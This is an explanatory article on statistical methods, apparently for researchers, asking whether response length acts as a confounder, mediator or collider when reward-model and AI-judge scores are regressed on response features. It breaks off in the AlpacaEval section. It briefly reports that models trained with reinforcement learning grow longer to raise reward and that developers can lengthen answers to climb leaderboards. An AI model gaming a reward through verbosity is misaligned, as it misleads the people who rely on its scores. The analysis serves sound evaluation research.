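# Response length as mediator or confounder in regressions of reward scores

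## Reward scores, response features and the length control

A reward score is a number that represents the quality of an AI system's response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, pick the best of several drafts and rank competing systems. The scores come from either a reward model, a model trained on preference data to score responses, or an AI judge, a language model prompted to score a response or choose between two. Neither comes with a reliable account of what earns a high score, so researchers measure features of many responses, such as correctness, relevance, lists or hedging, and regress the scores on them. Most of these regressions also control for response length, because reward models and AI judges have often favoured long answers over equally good short ones. But long answers also tend to contain more content, which makes the length control harder to interpret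 than it looks.

### How a response gets its score

Training a reward model starts with pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then took a language model, gave it an output layer that produces a single number, and adjusted it until the summary people preferred tended to get the higher number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

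$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the score. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers the first response. The chance is 73% if the first response scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training maximizes the probability, under this formula, of the choices people made.

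The formula uses only the difference between two scores. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*, adding the same constant to every score for one prompt leaves every comparison within that prompt unchanged. So if an answer about tax scores 3 and an answer about cooking scores 2, the tax answer isn't necessarily better, and it is safer for a regression to compare responses to the same prompt.

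A very small gap in reward scores can still decide which response is chosen. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. The long, well-formatted answer invents an "autumn hormone", and the short one is correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. Software that keeps the higher-scoring response would keep the false answer, although the formula turns that gap into a preference of only 50.4% to 49.6%.

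An AI judge needs no special training on pairs. It is given written instructions and returns a verdict in words or digits. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangements, in which the judge either compares two answers or grades one. In either case, it may also see a reference solution. Grades for single answers can go into a regression just as a reward model's scores do, but they are coarser. Zheng and colleagues warn that these grades may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. A comparison yields only a choice, so it needs a slightly different regression.

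### Regressing scores on features

Suppose a person asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take for back pain. Answer A gives the dose and the interval between doses in 80 words. Answer B has 240 words. It starts with the same 80, followed by a 50-word warning that people who take blood thinners or have had a stomach ulcer should ask a doctor first, and then 110 words that repeat the dosing advice. The warning adds to the answer's completeness, which is how much of the content the prompt calls for appears in the response. The repetition is padding, which is text that adds length without adding relevant content. Suppose also that a reward model scores A at 1.00 and B at 2.15. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B then has a 76% chance of being preferred to A.

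To find out what the reward model pays for, a researcher would collect many such answers to many prompts and fit an equation like this one:

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{correct}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{relevant}_{ij} + \beta_3\,\text{lists}_{ij} + \beta_4\,\text{hedges}_{ij} + \beta_5\,\text{warning}_{ij} + \lambda \ln(\text{length}_{ij}) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The left side is the score of response $j$ to prompt $i$. The constant $\alpha_i$ captures whatever all responses to that prompt have in common, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part of the score that the features don't explain. Length may be measured in words, characters or tokens (the word pieces that language models process). Researchers often take its logarithm, so that an increase from 80 to 160 words counts as much as one from 160 to 320.

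*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) fits a regression of this form to human ratings of 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The ratings came from 1,396 people, on a scale from 1 to 100. The regression includes twelve text features and separate constants for each conversation, each model and each position on the screen. Length has the largest coefficient. A response one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation gets 5.56 more points. The corresponding figures are 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals and disclaimers. Phrases of caution make almost no difference (0.05).

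With pairs, the researcher subtracts one response's equation from the other's. The prompt's constant drops out, and only differences remain. If answers A and B match on everything except the warning and the length, this leaves

$$s_B - s_A = \beta_5 + \lambda \ln(240/80) + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A).$$

When the data contain choices but no scores, the same differences go inside $\sigma$, which gives a logistic regression. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) uses this method with 27,734 pairs and three AI judges. It fits a separate regression for each feature, with the difference in word count as the only control, and reports how much the predicted chance of winning changes when the feature switches from favouring one response to favouring the other. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos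 and Chiang) studies a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, and divides the difference in length by the total length of both answers. The ibuprofen pair would get 160/320, or 0.5, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens would get 20/1020, or about 0.02.

Each coefficient in these equations is an expected difference in score. For example, $\beta_5$ is the expected difference between a response with the warning and one without it, when both answer the same prompt and match on every other feature in the equation. If the fitted values are $\beta_5 = 0.60$ and $\lambda = 0.50$, the equation splits B's lead into 0.60 for the warning and $0.50 \times \ln 3$, or 0.55, for the extra length.

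To hold length fixed, the regression compares existing answers of similar length with and without a warning, and it relies on the fitted curve where few such answers exist. A 240-word answer with a warning is compared with a 240-word answer without one, whose author may have used those 50 words for more repetition or for a useful note about taking the tablets with food. In an 80-word answer, the warning must replace 50 words of other content. The length-controlled coefficient therefore measures the value of a warning as a use of 50 words, relative to the other uses in the data. The change in score when someone adds a warning to answer A and makes it longer is a different quantity.

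Researchers usually report $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the regression accounts for, alongside the coefficients. It ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, the identity of the model and the screen position alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.195 within conversations. Adding seven features meant to capture qualities such as relevance and coherence raised it to 0.226. Adding five others instead, including length, raised it to 0.231, and adding all twelve raised it to 0.256. About three quarters of the variation in how people rated answers to the same prompt therefore remained unexplained. The two groups of features added 0.031 and 0.036 separately but 0.061 together, so the variation they explain overlaps slightly, and $R^2$ does not show which group the overlap should be attributed to. A high $R^2$ for length is not evidence of bias either,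 because a reward model that rewarded only completeness would also produce scores that follow length closely if complete answers tended to be long.

### Why length became the standard control

In one of the first large experiments, Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the influence of length by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Their trained models still wrote longer summaries than the human ones, so they ran a logistic regression of people's choices on which system wrote each summary and on the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero to estimate the preference between summaries of equal length. This correction reduced the preference for their models over the human summaries by about 5 percentage points, and the largest model still won about 65% of the time. They called length a confounding factor, but also wrote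 that the better length might depend on the desired balance of conciseness and coverage. Their models had improved most in coverage of the original post, so some of the preference that the correction removed may well have been due to better coverage.

Zheng and colleagues named this worry verbosity bias and tested for it by padding answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

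*A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), did more than any other study to make researchers suspect length when reward scores rise. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that its outputs earn more reward. The reward models were built from three preference datasets: WebGPT (questions with long answers that people compared), Stack (technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with machine-made preferences). Outputs grew longer on all three. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted outputs into length bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. They called the weighted average of those differences the non-length reward gain.

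Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward models with a reward that depended only on how close an output's length was to a target. The next table shows their results. Win rates are against the model before reinforcement learning, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
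| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bins | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In the last two rows, a reward with no information about content did about as well as a learned one. Those win rates come from AI models simulating annotators, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these models may also have favoured longer responses.

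Annotators' preference for length cannot be the full explanation, however. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight outputs from the untrained model gave longer answers than training on length did (141 tokens against 118), yet those answers won only 48% of the time. The length-only training also kept the usual penalty for departing from the starting model's way of writing. Without that penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to become more descriptive to write longer answers. If they are right, rewarding length also added some content. The 2% for WebGPT then needs careful interpretation too, because comparing outputs within a length bin holds length fixed, and any improvement that came from saying more would have moved an output into another bin.

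The reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. Within sets of eight outputs for the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference data favored longer responses much less strongly. Always choosing the longer response would have matched the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

Newer systems respond less uniformly to length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words. An older model scored the wordy version higher, while several recent ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, scored it lower, sometimes below a concise wrong answer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five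 AI judges favoured expanded answers, Claude favoured the shorter ones and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of a complete one, all five preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. A judge can evidently penalise padding and reward completeness, and a regression with a single length coefficient will combine the two effects.

### What the control does to the warning

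Adding only the warning to answer A lengthens it from 80 words to 130 and, under the invented coefficients for the ibuprofen answers, raises the predicted score by $0.60 + 0.50 \times \ln(130/80)$, or 0.84. The length-controlled regression attributes 0.60 of that to the warning and the other 0.24 to length, even though the warning added those words. The repetition, which takes the answer from 130 words to 240, adds another 0.31, also attributed to length. Omitting length from the regression can also mislead. If warnings in the data usually came with as much repetition as in answer B, the warning's coefficient would rise to about 1.15 because it would include the effect of the repetition.

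A similar choice arises in medical evaluation. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a length adjustment for open-ended clinical tasks that estimates how scores rise with length, then lowers the scores of responses longer than a reference length and raises those of shorter ones. Under such a rule, a 50-word warning improves a response's adjusted score only if it adds more to the raw score than the adjustment subtracts for the extra 50 words.

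Whether the disputed 0.24 should be attributed to length or to the warning depends on why length and score are correlated. Length might be a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the score, or a mediator, a variable through which the feature affects the score. The fitted equation is the same in both cases. If the warning made the answer longer, holding length fixed could remove either a bias towards wordiness or part of the warning's value.

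## Confounder, mediator and collider: three roles of length in one regression

A confounder and a mediator can produce exactly the same correlations, so researchers have to use what they know about how the responses were produced to decide which role length plays. For example, it matters whether a system's responses are longer because they contain more information or because they ramble. Researchers usually draw their assumptions as a causal diagram, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second.

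Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use such diagrams to separate good controls, which bring a coefficient closer to the effect the researcher wants, from bad ones, which move it further away. The answer depends on where the control, $Z$, sits between two other variables:

- In $X \to Z \to Y$, $Z$ is a mediator. A warning makes an answer longer, and the extra length raises the score. Holding length fixed cuts off that part of the warning's effect.
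- In $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$, $Z$ is a confounder. It makes $X$ and $Y$ correlate even if neither affects the other, and holding it fixed removes that correlation.
- In $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$, $Z$ is a collider. $X$ and $Y$ may be unrelated overall, but holding $Z$ fixed makes them correlate.

Cinelli and colleagues illustrate colliders, the least intuitive of the three roles, with a puzzle from epidemiology. Babies of smokers have a higher risk of dying than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight the pattern reverses. Smoking probably doesn't protect those babies. If a non-smoker's baby is very light, there must be another cause, perhaps a birth defect or malnutrition, which may be more dangerous than smoking. Comparing only light babies therefore links not smoking with these other causes. Similarly, when we compare only answers of equal length, an answer with less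 relevant content must have more of something else.

A path in a diagram is any route along the arrows between the exposure and the score, whichever way the arrows point. If the arrows all point from the exposure towards the score, the path carries part of the exposure's effect. A back-door path starts with an arrow pointing into the exposure, so any correlation it carries isn't an effect of the exposure. A good set of controls blocks every back-door path, leaves the causal paths open and opens no new spurious paths.

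Cinelli and colleagues show that a simpler rule often given in textbooks, to control for variables that come before the exposure but not for those that come after, fails in both directions. Some earlier variables are colliders, so controlling for them can introduce bias, while some later variables can be controlled for without adding bias. For example, if length had no effect on a reward model's score, and nothing else affected both length and the score, adding length to a regression of the score on completeness would leave the completeness coefficient unbiased and only make it less precise.

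### Total effects and controlled direct effects

The ibuprofen warning has two different effects that a researcher might want to know. Let $X$ be 1 if an answer has the warning and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\mathrm{do}(X=1)$ mean that someone puts the warning in, as opposed to finding an answer that already has it. Then

$$\text{total effect} = E[s \mid \mathrm{do}(X=1)] - E[s \mid \mathrm{do}(X=0)]$$

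$$\text{controlled direct effect at } \ell = E[s \mid \mathrm{do}(X=1), \mathrm{do}(L=\ell)] - E[s \mid \mathrm{do}(X=0), \mathrm{do}(L=\ell)]$$

where $s$ is the score, $L$ is the length and $\ell$ is the length at which someone holds the answer. If the invented coefficients for the ibuprofen answers were causal, the total effect of adding the warning to answer A would be 0.84 and its controlled direct effect would be 0.60. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, calls the difference divided by the total effect the proportion eliminated, which here is 0.24/0.84, or 29%.

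The 0.60 applies at every length only because the regression has no interaction term between the warning and length. If a warning raised the reward score more in long answers, the controlled direct effect would be larger at 240 words than at 80, and one coefficient couldn't represent both.

A controlled direct effect also needs stronger assumptions than a total effect. The researcher has to account for common causes of the mediator and the outcome, as well as common causes of the exposure and the outcome. VanderWeele stresses that the mediator and outcome's common causes remain a concern even in a randomised experiment. For example, if researchers add warnings to randomly chosen answers, the lengths still aren't random, because the original answers differed in length for reasons that may also affect their scores.

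In VanderWeele's example, a trial randomly assigned people to cognitive behavioural therapy. After three months, those who received therapy had fewer symptoms of depression but were also more likely to be taking antidepressants. A researcher might regress symptoms on both therapy and antidepressant use to find out whether therapy worked only by getting people to take medication. In that regression, antidepressants appear to make depression worse, and the direct effect of therapy is larger than its total effect. This is probably because people in harder circumstances, such as a bereavement, were more likely to take antidepressants.

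### When the length control removes a bias

In the next example, a reward model gives nothing for lists, but lists and long answers both come from a wordy style. Let $V$ be the wordiness of the style, $F$ the number of lists, $L$ the length and $R$ the score:

$$F = V + u, \qquad L = V + w, \qquad R = 0.5L$$

The terms $V$, $u$ and $w$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so all quantities are deviations from an average.

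A regression of $R$ on $F$ alone gives lists a coefficient equal to their covariance with the score divided by their variance. The covariance is $0.5 \times 1$, because lists and length share only $V$, and the variance is 2. The coefficient is therefore 0.25, and lists seem to raise the score. Adding length to the regression removes this confounding, so the coefficient on lists falls to 0 and the coefficient on length takes its true value of 0.5.

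Style is the common cause here, and length isn't strictly a confounder because it doesn't cause the lists. But length lies on the back-door path $F \leftarrow V \to L \to R$, so holding it fixed blocks the path. Controlling for $V$ would work too, but style is hard to measure and length is easy. Cinelli and colleagues class both variables as good controls. Many researchers would call length a confounder in this situation, which does no harm as long as the arrows in the causal graph are right.

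### When the length control creates a bias

Now let $C$ be an answer's completeness and $P$ its padding, again independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Both take up space, and the score depends on content, length and padding:

$$L = C + P, \qquad R = C + 0.3L - 0.2P$$

The reward model adds 1.0 to the score for each unit of content and 0.3 for each unit of length, and subtracts 0.2 for each unit of padding. The researcher can measure completeness and length but not padding.

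Substituting $C + P$ for $L$ gives $R = 1.3C + 0.1P$. Since padding is unrelated to completeness, a regression on $C$ alone gives $C$ a coefficient of 1.3. This is the correct total effect, with 1.0 from the content itself and 0.3 from the length it adds.

If the researcher adds length, they might expect to get the direct effects, 1.0 for completeness and 0.3 for length. But padding is whatever length remains after the content, so $P = L - C$, and the score becomes

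$$R = 1.3C + 0.1(L - C) = 1.2C + 0.1L.$$

Completeness gets 1.2 and length gets 0.1. Neither is the direct effect, although the regression predicts every score perfectly.

The following table shows why, using three answers whose length is one unit above average.

| Completeness | Padding | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Completeness and padding are unrelated across all answers, but in this group each extra unit of completeness comes with one unit less padding, because length is a collider (a common effect of the two) and is held fixed. Each step down the table raises the score by 1.0 for the added content and by another 0.2 for the reduced padding. The regression attributes both gains to completeness, so it overstates the effect of completeness. It also understates the effect of length. Among equally complete answers, the longer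 ones are longer only because of padding, so the length coefficient combines the 0.3 gain for length with the 0.2 deduction for padding.

In a diagram, the trouble comes from the path $C \to L \leftarrow P \to R$, which stays closed until someone holds length fixed. Cinelli and colleagues give a general formula for the resulting bias in linear models:

$$\text{bias} = -\frac{abc}{1 - a^2}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the effects of completeness and of the unmeasured variable on length, and $c$ is the unmeasured variable's direct effect on the score. Completeness, length and the unmeasured variable are each rescaled to a variance of 1. In the example, $a = b = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $c = -0.2$, so the bias is +0.2.

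Longer answers are usually more complete and contain more unmeasured text, so $a$ and $b$ are positive and the direction of the bias depends on the sign of $c$. Controlling for length overstates the direct effect of completeness if the unmeasured text is padding that lowers the reward, and understates it if the text is useful content. Similarly, the length-controlled coefficient on the ibuprofen warning depends on what other answers of the same length contain in place of the warning's 50 words.

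Researchers sometimes use the same two regressions to estimate how much of an effect passes through a mediator. One method, which VanderWeele calls the difference method, takes the exposure's coefficient in the regression without the mediator and subtracts its coefficient in the regression with the mediator, which here gives 1.3 − 1.2, or 0.1. The product method multiplies the effect of the exposure on the mediator by the mediator's coefficient, which gives 1 × 0.1, also 0.1. The two methods always agree in linear regressions, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right, and here the correct figure is 0.3.

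A larger penalty for padding would reverse the sign of the length coefficient. If the reward model deducted 0.5 per unit of padding, the same substitution would give $R = 1.5C - 0.2L$. Length would seem to lower scores, although the reward model still adds 0.3 for each unit of length, and the apparent direct effect of completeness, 1.5, would exceed its total effect of 1.3. The antidepressant trial showed the same pattern.

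Controlling for length can remove one bias and introduce another in the same regression. In the wordy-style example, suppose that $w$, the part of length that doesn't come from style, is useful content that the reward model also rewards directly, so that $R = 0.5L + w$. Lists still have no effect on the score. Their coefficient is 0.25 without length in the regression, as before, and −0.33 with it. Adding length closes the back-door path through style but opens a path through the useful content, because among answers of equal length, those with more lists tend to have a wordier style and therefore less content. The controlled estimate is further from the true value of zero than the uncontrolled one. If the direct weight on $w$ were 0.5 instead of 1, the controlled coefficient would be −0.17, and controlling for length would improve the estimate.

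Cinelli and colleagues describe this structure under the heading "Damned if you do, damned if you don't". The diagram alone doesn't show which bias is worse, so they suggest working out how strong the unmeasured influences would have to be to change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues' estimate of 1.93 points for lists and headings in human ratings came from a regression that included length, so it could be too high or too low, although the other text features in the regression should absorb some of the missing content.

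### The role of length depends on the exposure

In the same set of answers and scores, length can play different roles depending on which variable's effect the researcher wants to estimate. When the exposure is a feature of the response, length can be a mediator or a confounder. A warning adds words, so length is a mediator. A cheerful tone adds few words, but if the systems that write cheerfully also write at length, then length lies on a back-door path between tone and score. For many features, length probably plays both roles. A list, for example, adds some characters of its own and is also a sign of a longer style.

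Length can also be a common cause in the strict sense, but only if it is set before the content. If some users ask for an answer in under 100 words, the limit shortens the answer and restricts how complete it can be. A researcher studying completeness would have good reason to control for the limit. The final word count is only a rough proxy for the limit, because the content also affects the count.

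When length is the exposure, the researcher must decide which other variables to control for. In the padding example, regressing score on length alone gives a coefficient of 0.70, since longer answers tend to have more content as well as more padding. Completeness is a common cause of length and score here, and controlling for it lowers the coefficient to 0.1, which is the effect of lengthening an answer with padding. Completeness is therefore a good control for estimating the effect of padding, but length is a bad control for estimating the total effect of completeness. A researcher who interprets every coefficient in this regression as the same kind of effect will get at least one of them wrong.

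The third possible exposure is the system that wrote the response. If all systems answer the same prompts, length can't be a confounder of either kind, because the length of an answer doesn't affect which system wrote it. Length is a mediator, as are completeness, tone and everything else that differs between the systems' answers.

That makes the controlled direct effect of a system especially hard to estimate. Suppose a stronger and a weaker system write the same number of answers, and the stronger one is better only because its answers are more complete. Let $S$ be 1 for the stronger system and −1 for the weaker one, and let $C = S + e$, where $e$ is independent with variance 1. Length and score depend on completeness and padding as before. The coefficients on $S$ are as follows.

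| Variables in the regression | Coefficient on the system |
|---|---|
| System | 1.3 |
| System and length | 0.6 |
| System, length and completeness | 0 |

The controlled direct effect, with length held fixed by intervention, is 1.0, but none of the regressions produces it. Omitting completeness distorts the comparison at equal lengths, while controlling for it removes the source of the stronger system's advantage. VanderWeele describes this as a special case in which the exposure affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Ordinary regression is then insufficient even if the researcher has measured everything, and other methods, such as marginal structural models, are needed.

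*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) is one of the few studies of language models that explicitly treats length as a mediator. The exposure is an intervention that removes internal directions associated with empathy from a Gemma model. After the intervention, GPT-4o scored the model's answers to 50 prompts 0.40 points lower for cognitive empathy. It also scored longer answers higher, by 0.0067 points per word. With length and prompt held fixed, the estimated change shrank to −0.13 (confidence interval −0.35 to 0.08). Scores from a separate empathy classifier did not rise with length, and they still fell after the same adjustment.

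*Detection != Reliable Control* concludes that the judge's larger drop is partly a length effect, and bases its claim on the classifier. This is cautious, but 0.13 could be too small. A model that stops acknowledging how someone feels will leave out some sentences, so the lost length is part of the lost empathy. The paper does warn that, because length comes after the intervention, adjusting for it can't rule out other changes that the intervention caused.

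### Can length change on its own?

To interpret 1.0 and 0.3 as direct effects, we have to assume that an answer's length could change while its content and padding stay the same. This is impossible with a finished text, because changing its length means adding or deleting words, and those words will be relevant, repetitive, polite or something else. One might therefore object that "the effect of length" doesn't refer to anything in particular.

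Epidemiologists have argued for years about the same problem with obesity. In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), Hernán and Taubman object to studies that estimate the effect of body mass index on mortality without specifying how the index would change. A person might reach an index of 20 through exercise or liposuction, with different effects on survival. If the data don't show how each person got there, the outcome "at an index of 20" is too vague for a meaningful comparison.

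In a book passage quoted on the causal inference blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), VanderWeele observes that it's easy to imagine a patient taking one pill instead of another with the rest of the world unchanged, but harder to imagine yesterday having been ten degrees cooler without asking what else would have had to be different. Length is like temperature in this respect, because it's hard to picture a longer answer with everything else the same until one knows what the extra words are.

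*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* disputes the objection, arguing that it would limit epidemiologists to studying interventions and rule out obesity, high blood pressure and inherited gene variants as causes, even though the field has studied such states successfully. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl also maintains that factors nobody can manipulate have real consequences. He analyses them with structural causal models, which are sets of equations like the ones for $L$ and $R$ above.

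In practice, the effect of length becomes well defined once the researcher specifies the edit that changes it. The next table does this for the example with padding.

| Edit | Change in length | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Add one unit of relevant content | +1 | +1.3 |
| Add one unit of padding | +1 | +0.1 |
| Add half a unit of each | +1 | +0.7 |
| Replace one unit of padding with relevant content | 0 | +1.2 |

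These numbers have all appeared already as regression coefficients. The coefficient on completeness is 1.3 when completeness is the only regressor, and the coefficient on length is 0.7 when length is the only regressor. With both in the regression, the coefficients are 1.2 for completeness and 0.1 for length. So the 1.2 is biased as an estimate of the direct effect, but it equals the effect of replacing padding with content. That effect may be the one needed to advise writers who have a fixed word limit.

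The direct effects of 1.0 and 0.3 don't correspond to any edit in the table. A better regression can't produce them either, because the equation $R = 1.3C + 0.1P$ gives the same score for every possible text without a length term. The 0.3 has a meaning only if the reward uses length as a separate input. That happens when developers add a length bonus to a reward model's score, since they can then change the bonus without changing the text. It would also happen if a judge formed an impression of an answer's length apart from its impression of the content. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) makes a similar distinction for texts in general, between the property a writer puts into a text and the property its reader perceives. The first has the advantage that people could change it, at least in theory, for example by asking writers to use it.

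Research on the effects of language has other names for some of these quantities. *Text-Transport* (2023) calls the effect of an attribute together with whatever usually accompanies it the natural effect, and the effect of the attribute alone the isolated effect. Its example is optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion. It estimates natural effects because optimism without positive emotion is hard to interpret. The 0.7 in the table is a natural effect of length, since answers one unit longer have, on average, half a unit more content and half a unit more padding. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) uses the isolated effect instead, which it defines as an average over all possible variations of the rest of the text. An estimate is valid only if the researcher has a good approximation of the rest of the text. This requirement is awkward for length, because length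 is a measure of that same text.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define an attribute partly by the edit that changes it. They have a language model rewrite a response to change one attribute, and compare the rewards. Asking for a more helpful response therefore changes a different attribute from asking for a more helpful one "providing additional relevant information or clarification". Reber and colleagues accept this and write that "ambiguity in interventions is unavoidable". They also distinguish the effect on responses that already have an attribute from the effect on those that lack it, so lengthening short answers may change the reward by a different amount than shortening long ones.

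Comparing different ways of adding words can also test whether length itself matters. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes an argument that if several treatments made people lose weight by different means and improved their health by similar amounts, the weight loss would be a plausible cause of the improvement. Similarly, if relevant detail, repetition and polite filler all raised a score by similar amounts per word, length would be the natural explanation. For many judges, the evidence so far is against that explanation. In *Judging the Judges*, all five judges strongly preferred complete answers to truncated ones, but they disagreed about expanded ones.

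### What researchers mean when they call length a confounder

Researchers often use "confounder" for any influence of length that they consider unwanted. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plot a reward model's scores for 4,000 outputs against their lengths, find a strong correlation and call length a confounding factor. In their causal diagram, the reward depends on a set of features, $(x, y)$, that reflects what the person really wants, and on a nuisance feature $z$, length. The implied exposure is therefore the helpful features of a response, and the outcome is the preference from which the reward model learns.

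They suggest that length and the helpful features may correlate because they share a cause, or because of biases in data collection, such as annotators who favour longer sentences. A shared cause would create a back-door path, as the wordy style did for lists, and length would then be a good control. The annotators' bias makes length affect the preference, but it doesn't explain why length correlates with helpful features. If helpful responses are long because the help takes words, length is a mediator, and a method that removes its influence will also remove part of the reason those responses were preferred. In the rest of their paper, $y$ stands for the response, and length is a property of the response, so it isn't obvious how $z$ could vary separately.

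*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses both "confounder" and "mediator". It studies a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a system's answers with those of a baseline system, and uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both wrote equally long answers. The paper calls the judge's preference for longer outputs a known confounder, but it also describes length as one of several "undesirable mediators" and says its approach comes from methods for controlled direct effects. The exposure is the system that wrote the answer, so "mediator" is the accurate term.

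Calling the effect that runs through length "undesirable" is a separate judgment that cannot be read off a causal diagram. It is reasonable if the extra words are padding, but if a system's answers are longer because they cover more, users want part of that effect. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare the systems as if their answers had the same length. Their estimate is a controlled direct effect only if nothing unmeasured affects both the length of an answer and the judge's preference, and completeness very likely affects both.

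Later papers have often kept the label "confounder" and dropped "mediator". *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes length-controlled evaluation as removing a confounding factor, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) states that length can confound preference-based evaluations. In the second paper, the exposure is the training method, which comes before the length of anything the trained model writes, so length is a mediator. One method, QGLAS, scored 20.40 on a set of hard prompts without length control and 17.30 with it. Training on quality alone scored 16.60 with length control. Some of the 3.10 points that length control removed from the QGLAS score may be a real result of the training, and the adjustment can't show how many. If length were a confounder, all 3.10 would be an error in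 the original score.

When the exposure is a feature of the response, calling length a confounder is more defensible. Wedgwood and colleagues control for length because features often correlate with "superficial properties of responses, most notably length". They are careful to call their estimates associations between features and preferences. But some of their features may well describe how much an answer covers, and length isn't superficial for those features.

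In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) instead treat length as the exposure and the true reward as the outcome. The true reward is the actual quality of the response, which a reward model only approximates. The paper describes a direct path from length to true reward through comprehensiveness, meaning that length can improve a response by giving it room to cover more. It also describes mediated effects of hedging, sycophancy and "verbosity compensation".

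This seems to reverse the arrow in the padding example, where completeness caused length. Both directions are plausible, depending on when the length is set. A penalty or word limit that restricts length in advance determines how much a response can cover, whereas the content of a finished response determines its word count.

The meaning of "direct" also changes. For Dubois and colleagues, the direct effect is what remains of a system's advantage after removing the path through length. For Lamparth and colleagues, the direct path runs from length to the reward without passing through any other feature on the researcher's list. If the researcher added comprehensiveness to the list, the same path would count as mediated.

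Lamparth and colleagues don't assume that preference data can reveal which of these diagrams is correct. They note that a regression coefficient for length measures association, not a controlled direct effect. To estimate that effect, a researcher would have to intervene on the responses or make strong independence assumptions that preference data don't justify.

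## Length control in comparisons between systems

Leaderboards rank AI systems by how often people or AI judges prefer their answers. Two of the best known, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, have published rankings adjusted for length. Length is a mediator in these comparisons, so the adjusted rankings are meant to estimate a controlled direct effect, which is the advantage a system would keep if its answers were as long as its rival's. Whether users should care about that advantage depends on what the extra words added to the answers.

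### The AlpacaEval regression

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The system under test and a baseline system, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. An AI judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that it prefers the tested system's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois and colleagues recount that the benchmark originally had no length adjustment because the human annotators in its data had biases similar to the judge's. This choice became harder to defend when AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard, because developers could raise their systems' rankings by making the answers longer.

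The correction starts with a logistic regression of the judge's preferences. With a fixed baseline, it simplifies to

$$P(\text{judge prefers system } m) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\mathrm{sd}(L_m - L_b)}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x\right).$$

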